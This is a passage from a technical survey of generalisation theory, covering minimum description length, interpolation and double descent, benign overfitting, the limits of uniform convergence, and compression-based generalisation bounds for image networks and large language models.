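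When λ approaches 0, the limit can be worse than guessing because even hypotheses that are nearly always wrong sometimes fit the data by chance, and the penalty is too weak to exclude them. When λ exceeds 10m, the data hardly matter. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their description lengths differ by about 3.2 bits, which becomes a penalty of more than 30m when multiplied by λ. Encoding the labels takes at most m bits, so the learner selects the first hypothesis even if the second is perfect. Zhu and Srebro leave open what happens between m/log m and 10m.

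No fixed λ guarantees the best result, so for classification no fixed learning rate does either. Setting λ near √m, which roughly matches the penalty in SRM, brings the expected true risk to within about 1/√m of L*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the length of the best hypothesis.

Standard MDL is also proportionally worse when there is little noise. If L* is 1%, its worst-case limit is 5.4%, more than five times L*, whereas if L* is 10%, the limit is 28%, less than three times L*.

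These are worst cases over misspecified models. If the noise is the same for every input, standard MDL eventually reaches the best error. But the number of examples it needs depends on the code and the source, and no sample size is enough for all of them. Zhu and Srebro show that with 10% noise and a large sample, the worst-case error over all codes and sources stays above 10% but does not exceed about 18%.

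### The shortest program that fits noisy data

The catastrophic result for λ near 0 depends on an unfavourable code. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) studies a more natural code that describes each hypothesis as a program in a general-purpose language. The learner outputs the shortest program that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones.

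Suppose a short program h* gives the correct labels, but noise flips each label with probability 10%, independently of the input. With 10,000 examples, about 1,000 labels are flipped. A program can fit all the labels by running h* and storing a list of the exceptions. If each input is 1,000 bits long, the list takes about a million bits. New inputs will almost never be on the list, so this program, like h*, is wrong on 10% of new labels.

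A much shorter program uses a seeded hash function, which turns an input and a string of bits called the seed into a 0 or a 1. Here it gives 1 for a random-looking 10% of inputs, and the program reverses the answer of h* whenever it does. For a given seed, the probability that the function picks out exactly the 1,000 flipped examples is

0.1^1,000 × 0.9^9,000 ≈ 2^−4,690.

With somewhat more than 2^4,690 seeds to choose from, we can expect at least one to work. The program then stores only this seed, which takes about 4,700 bits, and none of the inputs.

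Manoj and Srebro prove that some hash function has a suitable seed for every possible sample of a given size with a given number of flips. They know of no explicit formula for such a function, but a short program can go through all possible functions in a fixed order and use the first that has this property. The search would take impractically long, but running time does not count towards the length of a program.

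The hash function also reverses the answer on 10% of new inputs. The prediction is then wrong if noise flips the label and the program does not reverse its answer, or the other way round:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

The shortest program may work differently, but its error approaches the same 18%. It needs about 0.469 bits per example to encode the noise, and the hash construction shows that its total length is hardly more than this, so it has almost no bits left to record which inputs were in the sample. If it disagreed with h* on 10% of training inputs but at a noticeably different rate on new ones, it would contain that information. So it must disagree with h* on about 10% of new inputs too.

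The overfitting is therefore tempered, and the error approaches the same limit as it would from copying the label of the most similar training example. Of the two programs that fit the data perfectly, the shorter one predicts worse than the one with the long list of exceptions.

The limit also depends on how the noise is distributed across inputs. If a fair coin decides the labels of a fifth of inputs and the rest have no noise, the lowest possible error is again 10%, but the shortest program reaches it. This is because reversing an answer does not change the expected error where the label is a coin toss. For noise of any kind, Manoj and Srebro prove an upper limit of 28% when the best program has an error of 10%. They do not know whether the error can exceed 18%.

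The theorem does not cover the smallest neural network that fits the data, because the hash function in the proof takes far too long to compute.

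## Why did large neural networks seem to break both accounts?

Large neural networks can fit completely random labels, yet the same networks predict well when trained on real ones. ERM theory gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit anything. Minimum description length (MDL) allows large classes but balances fit against description length, whereas these networks fit all their training data, including the noise.

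### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularisation | Test accuracy, true labels, without | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
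|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.6 million parameters) | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (1.4 million) | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three-layer perceptron (1.7 million) | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

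The regularisation in the table is weight decay, which penalises large weights, plus random cropping of the images for the first two networks. Switching both off lowered the small Inception network's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but this is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m different inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at different points. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to a threshold and rises steadily after it, with one threshold just before each point. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one at a time, each to match the next point's label. For 50,000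 images, this takes just over 100,000 weights.

### What the experiment rules out

Without regularisation, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points. Such a bound is vacuous, because guessing already achieves a true risk of 90%. Bounds based on VC dimension are of this kind, as are those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels.

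Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the experiment also rules out the reply that training reaches only a small part of the class. The same training procedure found networks that fit random labels, so the set of networks it can reach is not small.

The random-label experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the particular hypothesis. A network that reproduces all 50,000 random labels almost certainly has a description of at least about 166,000 bits in any code fixed beforehand, so the Occam bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on the true labels could have a much shorter description, and later work on compression found informative bounds for some networks.

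The experiment also does not contradict any theorem of ERM theory, since a learner that is not guaranteed to succeed on every distribution can still succeed on a particular one.

### Why a perfect fit to noisy data has a large gap

Suppose noise makes the lowest possible true risk 10%. A model that interpolates the training data has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of at least 10%, so the gap between the two is at least 10 percentage points. More data cannot bring the gap below that, so no valid bound on it can shrink to zero.

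Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that such bounds are vacuous. This seems too strong, because a bound of exactly 10 points would prove that the model is as good as possible. But training error is not a fair guide to true risk here. This argument is weak when there is almost no noise, because q is then close to zero.

The Occam bound has a similar problem. With two labels and 10% noise, a hypothesis that fits all m examples must be at least about 0.469m bits long, because it has to encode the noise. The Occam bound for perfect fits then cannot fall below 0.469 × ln 2, or about 33%, so it can't show that an interpolating model comes close to the best possible error of 10%.

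### Double descent

In textbooks, the plot of true risk against model size is U-shaped, because small models underfit and large ones overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the plot past the interpolation threshold, the size at which models first fit the training data perfectly. The true risk peaked there and then fell again, typically below the bottom of the U. They called this "double descent", although Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

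In one experiment, researchers fitted a weighted sum of N fixed random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When several sets of weights fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm (length). At N = 10,000, the model was no better than guessing. With more features, it became more accurate than the best small model. A two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes showed a similar curve, with the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class.

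Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the learner has 100 examples with d independent, normally distributed features, and again takes the smallest perfect fit when there are several. Label noise then adds the following multiples of the noise variance to the expected squared error on new data.

| Features (d) | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
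| Added error | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The formula is d/(99 − d) below the threshold and 100/(d − 101) above it. With 100 features, exactly one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and a little noise can change it drastically. With 1,000 features, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the features.

The smallest fit also spreads the signal thinly, so if all 1,000 features matter equally, it misses about 90% of the variation they explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent mainly to the model's sensitivity to its sample, and cautions that larger models do not always generalise better. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports a rigorous account of the double descent curve for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but no complete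 theory beyond them.

### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Fitting noisy data perfectly does almost no harm to a model's predictions if a few features carry the signal and a very large number of unimportant ones absorb the noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved this for the perfect fit with the smallest weights and gave the exact conditions.

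Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Five signal features, each with variance 1, determine the label apart from noise. A million junk features each have variance 0.00001, so their total variance is 10.

1. The junk features of each training example form a vector that is nearly at right angles to those of all the other examples. The learner can therefore absorb the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's junk vector to the weights.
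2. The junk vector of a new example is nearly at right angles to all of these, so the absorbed noise hardly affects the prediction.
3. Absorbing a label in this way makes the weights longer. The smallest fit therefore uses the signal features for everything they can explain economically. It gives them almost the same weights as ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, and here the penalty shrinks them by about 1%.

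The noise adds about 0.6% of its variance to the expected error, with 5/1,000 coming through the signal features and 1,000/1,000,000 through the junk features.

The general condition concerns the spectrum of the data, which is the list of variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the inputs' principal directions. Suppose the first k directions are the important ones. The effective rank of the rest is

R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)² / (λ_(k+1)² + λ_(k+2)² + …),

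which equals the number of remaining directions if their variances are equal, and is smaller otherwise. Leaving out constants, the noise adds k/m + m/R_k times its variance to the error. Overfitting is therefore benign if k is much smaller than the sample size m and R_k is much larger. The total variance must also be small compared with m, or the fit distorts the signal.

These requirements are in tension. If the distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions, the variances must fall only slightly faster than 1/k. A much faster fall leaves too few directions to absorb the noise, and a slower one makes the total variance infinite. A much wider range of variance patterns works if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample size.

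The theorem shows that benign overfitting is possible, but networks may not achieve it. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, networks that fitted noisy labels perfectly showed tempered overfitting instead.

### Uniform convergence on only the models that training finds

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes a constructed problem in which uniform convergence fails to explain generalisation, even if we discard every hypothesis that training would not find on that problem.

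For example, we can train a linear classifier with one pass of gradient descent on 1,000 examples, each labelled +1 or −1. Each input has a signal part, which reveals the label, and a noise part, made of a million small random coordinates with a total variance of 32. The classifier's weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by that example's label. A prediction is correct if the classifier's output times the label is positive.

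| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | Wrong about 4 times in 100,000 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | Correct |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | Wrong |

Reversing the noise part of every training example gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small share of possible datasets, but as long as this share is below half, some dataset and its reversal both remain. The classifier trained on the first has a true risk near zero but gets every example in the second wrong. The bound must therefore be close to 100 percentage points, even if every classifier it covers predicts almost perfectly.

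Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that training finds fits that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

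The failure involves a classifier whose error on a sample is much higher than its true risk. This is harmless because a guarantee needs only an upper limit on L(h) − L_S(h). Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but respond that existing techniques in effect bound both sides. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated as one-sided, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

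Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that a one-sided bound always exists if a method's true risk approaches the best possible. We can define the bound over the set of the method's successful outputs. But such a bound doesn't explain why the method succeeds if we must first prove by other means that it does.

They also found a more useful bound, for linear regression with junk features. The largest gap between training error and true risk grows without limit among weight vectors no longer than the smallest perfect fit. But among the vectors in this set that fit the data perfectly, the worst true risk approaches the best possible. The bound needs both the small norm and the perfect fit. ERM theory uses a similar restriction when it assumes that some hypothesis is perfect and considers only hypotheses with no training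 errors. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the result to other norms and more general data.

Stability, the main alternative to uniform convergence, may not explain every case either. Katende (2026) argues in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* that in some benign regression problems, replacing one training example can noticeably change individual predictions even though the true risk stays low.

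### The same behaviour in simple models

Wilson argued in 2025 that none of this is peculiar to neural networks or contradicts long-standing theory. His explanation is a flexible class combined with a soft preference for simplicity, and he reproduced each phenomenon in a simpler model:

- A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise perfectly.
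- A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that places a prior directly on functions, fits CIFAR-10 perfectly when some labels are random. Its accuracy on new images falls gradually as more labels are randomised, as Zhang and colleagues had found for networks.
- A linear model with random features shows double descent. Its effective dimensionality, roughly the number of parameters that the data determine, rises up to the threshold and then falls.

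In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure meant to explain generalisation must distinguish real labels from random ones. Wilson notes that PAC-Bayes bounds make this distinction. They are directly related to the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior gives to the training labels. This probability falls as more labels are randomised. Its negative logarithm is the length of the mixture code in MDL, so random labels take more bits to describe.

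These examples show that a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well without contradicting the older theory. They explain neural networks less well, because Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference into its penalty by hand, whereas a network trained without explicit regularisation has no such penalty. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a soft preference is guaranteed to protect against overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem.

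### Measuring complexity without counting parameters

The (k/2) log₂ m formula does not apply when there are more parameters than examples, and the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code fails too. In linear regression with more features than examples, the model can fit any set of labels perfectly, so the sum that NML divides by is infinite.

*Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) repairs NML with a luckiness function based on the ridge penalty. It defines complexity as the expected number of extra bits that the best code of this kind needs compared with a code based on the true distribution.

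With m examples and d independent Gaussian features, this complexity grows in proportion to d while d is below m, but only as log d once d exceeds m. With 100 examples, going from 1,000 to 2,000 features therefore adds little. The complexity also depends on the spectrum of the data and the strength of the signal. It gives an upper bound on the error at the training inputs, but not directly at new inputs. The theory covers only linear and kernel models.

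Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that double descent may result from poor estimators. The regression table above supports this. Its peak appears because the learner fits the data as closely as possible even when d is near 100, and a suitable ridge penalty would remove most of the peak.

Another objection concerns how Belkin and colleagues measured model size. In their experiment with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, they increased the number of leaves per tree up to the threshold and the number of trees after it. In 2023, Curth and colleagues measured size as an effective number of parameters instead. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the curves for several methods then returned to the classical U shape, but the analysis did not address deep learning.

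### Do complexity measures predict which networks generalise?

If a measurable property of a trained model explains why it generalises well, that property should track the true risk as the training setup changes. Researchers have proposed many such properties, including the size of the weights and their distance from their initial values, but most have tracked the true risk poorly.

The norm fails to predict test error even for kernel models. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed handwritten digits with wavelets, the test error of the perfect fit with the smallest norm fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, but its norm rose from about 220 to 390. Nagarajan and Kolter tested published bounds on a five-layer network trained one example at a time. Each doubling of the training set reduced the test error by about a quarter but increased the bounds by about 60%. This mismatch was smaller when the network trained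 on larger batches.

Zhang and Louis (*Position*, 2025) report that large comparisons from 2019 and 2020 found no measure that worked under every change to training. In their own tests, Zhang and Louis varied one setting at a time. They trained a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing, using two common optimisers, SGD and Adam. One measure they tested was the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network.

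| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1, with no steady trend |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold |

The test error was nearly the same in all three cases. One reason for such instability is that many networks rescale the output of each layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten changes the norm but not the predictions. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, a training schedule can keep inflating the weights while the predictions stay identical at every step.

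A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser, but its value was almost the same for three image datasets of very different difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2026 and still considered it unclear whether explanations based on avoiding overfitting apply to practical networks.

A PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data did best of the measures in Zhang and Louis's tests. It ranked the datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the sample grew. But they calculated this probability with a Gaussian process that stands in for the network, so the bound cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features a network learns during training.

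## Can a large network be described in few enough bits?

Some large networks have descriptions short enough for the Occam bound to give a nontrivial guarantee, but the performance it guarantees is far below the networks' measured performance. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the bound limits the generalisation gap to 10 percentage points only if the description takes at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Even a gap of 50 points allows only about 36,000 bits, while writing out a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits.

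### How to shrink a network before encoding it

Most of the useful bounds come from networks that researchers restricted from the start of training. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

1. Generate random starting weights and a random projection matrix from a seed. Anyone with the seed can reproduce both, so they take almost no bits to describe.
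2. Train only a short list of numbers, w. The projection matrix turns w into a change to the weights, which confines the network to a small random subspace of its possible settings.
3. Make the change to each large weight matrix low-rank, meaning that it is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, thin matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million. This technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, was originally a way to fine-tune models cheaply.
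4. Round each number in w to one of a few levels, and train a little longer with the rounding in place.
5. Encode the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on the more common levels.
6. Add the bits needed to state the file's length and the settings chosen along the way, such as the length of w. Insert the total into the Occam bound.

If w contains 10,000 numbers that take 2 bits each, the description is about 20,000 bits long. With 50,000 images, the gap is at most 37 percentage points. A shorter w reduces this limit but usually makes the training error worse, so researchers try several lengths and keep the one with the lowest sum of the two.

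For a PAC-Bayes bound, training produces a distribution over weights, and its divergence from the prior takes the place of the bit count.

### Image networks

The first informative bounds for neural networks concerned image classifiers. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) credit Dziugaite and Roy with popularising PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017 for stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random for each prediction. In 2018 Arora and colleagues related a network's description length to how well its layers withstand small disturbances. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used code length to bound the error of pruned and rounded networks, and Lotfi and colleagues added random subspaces in 2022.

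These guarantees apply to the stochastic or compressed network, which usually predicts worse than the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend them to the original by training a compressible substitute and measuring how often the two disagree on images that neither was trained on. These images need no labels. The original can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or the two disagree, so its true risk is at most the substitute's true risk plus the disagreement rate.

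| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Test error of the substitute | 0.89% | 14.95% |
| Guaranteed limit for the substitute | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Guaranteed limit for the original | 3.45% | 35.06% |

For the same CIFAR-10 network, a bound that measures complexity by the size of the weights gave a limit of about 4 × 10²¹ percent, so 35% is a great improvement. But 35% is still six times the measured error, and compression contributes little to this result. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the substitute in full on half of the CIFAR-10 training data. The code, about 30 bytes long, describes only the later changes, and the bound uses only the remaining data. The best bound came from changes so small that they improved the substitute little or not at all, so in effect the other half of the data served mainly as a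 test set.

Their tightest limit for the original CIFAR-10 network, 17.36%, came from a substitute trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the rest, without compressing the weights. If the only aim is to certify a network, a test set is simpler and gives a tighter limit. A compression bound is worth computing because it could explain why the network generalises, but only if the bits describe what the network learned.

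### Language models with documents as samples

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Tokens within a text depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples. The loss on a document is the average number of bits needed to encode each of its tokens.

This loss has no upper limit, because the model may give the actual next token a probability near zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix in a little uniform guessing:

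new probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

where V is the number of possible tokens. With about 50,000 tokens and α = 10%, no token takes more than 19 bits, while the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits per token.

They applied the recipe to GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on a collection of web pages containing 9 billion tokens.

| How the model was compressed | Guaranteed limit (bits per token) | Measured loss on held-out text |
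|---|---|---|
| Random subspace and low-rank changes | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Rounding and encoding only, after ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Uniform guessing takes 15.62 bits per token, so the first three limits are informative. However, the best of them is for a model that often writes ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary model, which writes reasonable sentences, is vacuous. The bounds depend on real structure in language. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence before training, the bounds became worse, and the limit on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous.

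Lotfi and colleagues also trained four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, and concluded that larger models are more compressible. These models' limits were only slightly lower, at 11.95 to 12.10 bits, and did not fall steadily with size. The limit on how often the top guess is wrong improved for two of the four models and worsened for the other two. The larger models were tuned much less, so better limits may be possible for them.

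### Language models with tokens as samples

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counts tokens allows a much longer description. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) justifies counting tokens with Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to examples that are not independent. In place of independence, it requires that the difference between each token's loss and the loss expected from the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text was. The Occam bound then has the same form as before, with m equal to the number of tokens.

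This bound is loose enough to cover models trained in the ordinary way. The researchers downloaded versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights already rounded to about 2 bits each, and evaluated them on 1.2 trillion tokens. For GPT-2, they rounded the weights themselves and used the 9 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Parameters | Guaranteed limit (bits per token) | Guaranteed limit on wrong top guesses |
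|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

When the amount of data is fixed, the larger model in each family has the worse guarantee. At two bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits to describe. With 1.2 trillion training tokens, the guarantee allows its rate of wrong guesses to be about 20 percentage points higher on new text than on the training text. For a model with 7 billion weights, the gap is about 6 points. The larger model fits the training text better, but not by enough to make up the difference.

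Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, therefore uses a lot of data relative to the number of weights. The smaller LLaMA2 model has about 170 tokens for each weight in this calculation, whereas the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had more than 30 weights for each image. A language model may have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, but counting tokens instead of documents removes most of the apparent mystery of why it generalises. These bounds don't explain how the trained model can then learn a new task from a few examples.

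The guarantee limits the expected loss when the contexts in the training data are kept and each next token is drawn afresh, so it does not directly cover performance on new text. After "The capital of France is", the redrawn token would rarely differ from the original, but at the start of a sentence many continuations are possible, and memorising the one that occurred would not help. Lotfi and colleagues estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it closely tracked their performance on other datasets.

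Simple word statistics cannot match the GPT-2 bound. A table of how often each token follows the previous one gives a bound of 10.5 bits. Tables based on the previous two or four tokens need so many entries that their bounds rise to 15.3 and 22.4 bits, while GPT-2 models restricted to two and four tokens of context achieve 9.0 and 7.9 bits. Extending the context from 4 tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound only to 7.6 bits, so the bound mostly certifies short-range prediction.

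In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 models on number sequences and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost random sequences much sooner than sequences generated by short formulas, which take fewer bits to store.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features inside the model instead of bits in its weights. A second network rewrites a trained language model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and the bound depends on how many dictionary features are in use. The bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small, against 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, against 17.97. But both networks are fixed before the evaluation data arrive, so the feature count does not measure what the language model learned in training. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge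 that an ordinary test-set bound would be tighter. With their 70,000 test sequences, it would be below 8 bits for GPT-2.

### Why the guarantee can tighten as models grow

Larger models usually train on more data. For a fixed amount of computation, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines how the bound changes as models and their training data grow at this ratio.

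The key quantity is the complexity per token,

C ≈ (parameters / tokens) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2.

With 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9 at any size. Earlier token-level bounds contain the square root of C. Finzi and colleagues replace the largest term with one proportional to C itself, which is smaller when C is below 1. They can do this because they account for how much the loss varies from token to token around its expected value. When it varies less, the average converges faster. McAllester's version of the Occam bound is tighter at low error rates for the same reason.

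Their bound adds four terms to the training loss. They give the following typical sizes in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits.

| Term | Formula | Typical size | With more parameters, at a fixed ratio and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | C × ln V | 1.2 | Stays the same |
| Mixing in uniform guesses | √(2C) | 0.5 | Stays the same |
| Variation in the loss | Σ × √C | 0.03 | Falls |
| Quantisation error, the extra loss from rounding the weights | Measured directly | 0.1 | Falls |

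Here Σ measures the variation in the loss. The terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2. Uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the guarantee is informative, but it allows a loss nearly twice the training loss.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data and intermediate versions. They rounded the weights to 4 bits. According to their fitted curve, Σ falls from about 0.76 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, which lowers the bound by about 0.17 nats. Quantisation error also fell, because the same rounding reduces accuracy less in larger models. The two largest terms did not shrink, so the guaranteed gap narrows with scale but most of it remains. It would narrow faster if larger models also needed fewer bits per parameter.

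### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Stating every weight to the same precision wastes bits, since some weights hardly affect the output. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed giving each weight a normal distribution instead of a single value. Training adjusts the mean and spread of each distribution. With a wider spread, the weight takes fewer bits to describe, but the predictions are noisier, so the data take more bits.

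The cost of a noisy weight follows from an exchange between a sender and a receiver who have agreed on a prior P.

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w using a code based on P. At a very fine precision t, this takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, where P(w) is a probability density.
3. The sender transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the correct ones.
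4. The receiver now has all the training data, runs the same learning algorithm and obtains Q. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. These amount to −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) bits.

The random bits could have carried a useful message, so we subtract them from the description length. The precision t cancels, and the average net length is the divergence KL(Q‖P), which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds. Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 then takes 2.8 bits, and raising its standard deviation to 0.5 reduces this to 0.6 bits. A weight that the data don't constrain at all keeps the prior distribution and takes no bits.

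Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits-back" argument to Wallace in 1990. Codes of this kind are now called variational codes.

### Code lengths for real networks

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) showed that deep networks can compress their training labels even when the code also has to convey the model. They compared several codes for sending the labels to a receiver who already has the images, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which has 60,000 training images.

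| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels listed without a model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Practical network compression, weights only | Over 400 | 98.4% | Over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Training in a random subspace, weights only | Over 9 | 90% | Over 92 | 70% |
| Variational | 22–24 | 96–98% | 89 | 62–67% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45 | 93.3% |

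The ranges reflect slightly different figures in the paper's table and text. The variational code did badly, even though its training method minimises this code length. It favoured small networks that predict poorly. Blier and Ollivier could not say whether the cause was the optimisation, the restriction to simple distributions or the Bayesian approach itself.

The prequential code, which encodes each block of labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, was about half as long on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. It would have been shorter still if the early predictions had been better. On CIFAR-10, the best network's early predictions were worse than guessing, so its code became shorter than a plain list of the labels only after about 5,000 images.

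Blier and Ollivier also repeated the random-label experiment with a variational code on MNIST. With the true labels, about half of the description length was information in the weights. With random labels, the weights held no information, and encoding the labels took as many bits as listing them directly. Memorising random labels therefore saves no bits, so code length distinguishes true labels from random ones, which bounds based only on the hypothesis class cannot do.

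Even so, 45 kilobits is too many for a tight guarantee. With this number, the Occam bound would allow a gap of 56 percentage points for a network with a test error of about 7%. The number also cannot legitimately be used in the bound, because the bound requires a code fixed before any of the data arrive, and the receiver needs the training images to decode this message.

### Does prequential regret measure the complexity of the weights?

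A prequential message conveys the trained network along with the labels. Yang and colleagues investigate whether the message's regret, which is its extra length compared with encoding the labels using the final network, accounts for the bits that describe the weights.

The average regret is provably at least the description length of the trained weights. The code length for a set of weights depends on how often the training procedure would produce them from the same inputs if the labels were redrawn from the source. If the training procedure is random, the bits recovered by bits-back coding are subtracted from the description length.

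The theorem requires the network to give the training labels at least the probability that someone would assign to them after seeing only the inputs and the final weights. This condition is plausible if the network fits almost perfectly and many sets of labels would lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if the weights nearly determine the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, and it may often fail, because changing one label usually changes some weight slightly. The failure matters little near interpolation. With a fixed random seed, the inputs and labels determine the weights, so the weights can't take more bits to describe than the labels do. The average regret can therefore fall short of the description length by at most the training loss, which is close to zero near interpolation.

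Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of errors in a test set when a fixed pool of examples is split at random into training and test sets. This bound is vacuous because its code has to specify which examples were in the training set. A random split puts all of a network's errors in the test set with a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible splits. The bound can't exclude an event of that probability, so it always allows every test prediction to be wrong.

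On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 540 networks with different depths, batch sizes, weight decay, dropout rates and random seeds. The regret correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. The best competing measure reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors, and an estimate of the information in the weights reached only 0.25 and 0.08. The regret's correlation also exceeded 0.9 among 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Three of these networks had a negative regret because they underfitted so badly that the theorem does not apply.

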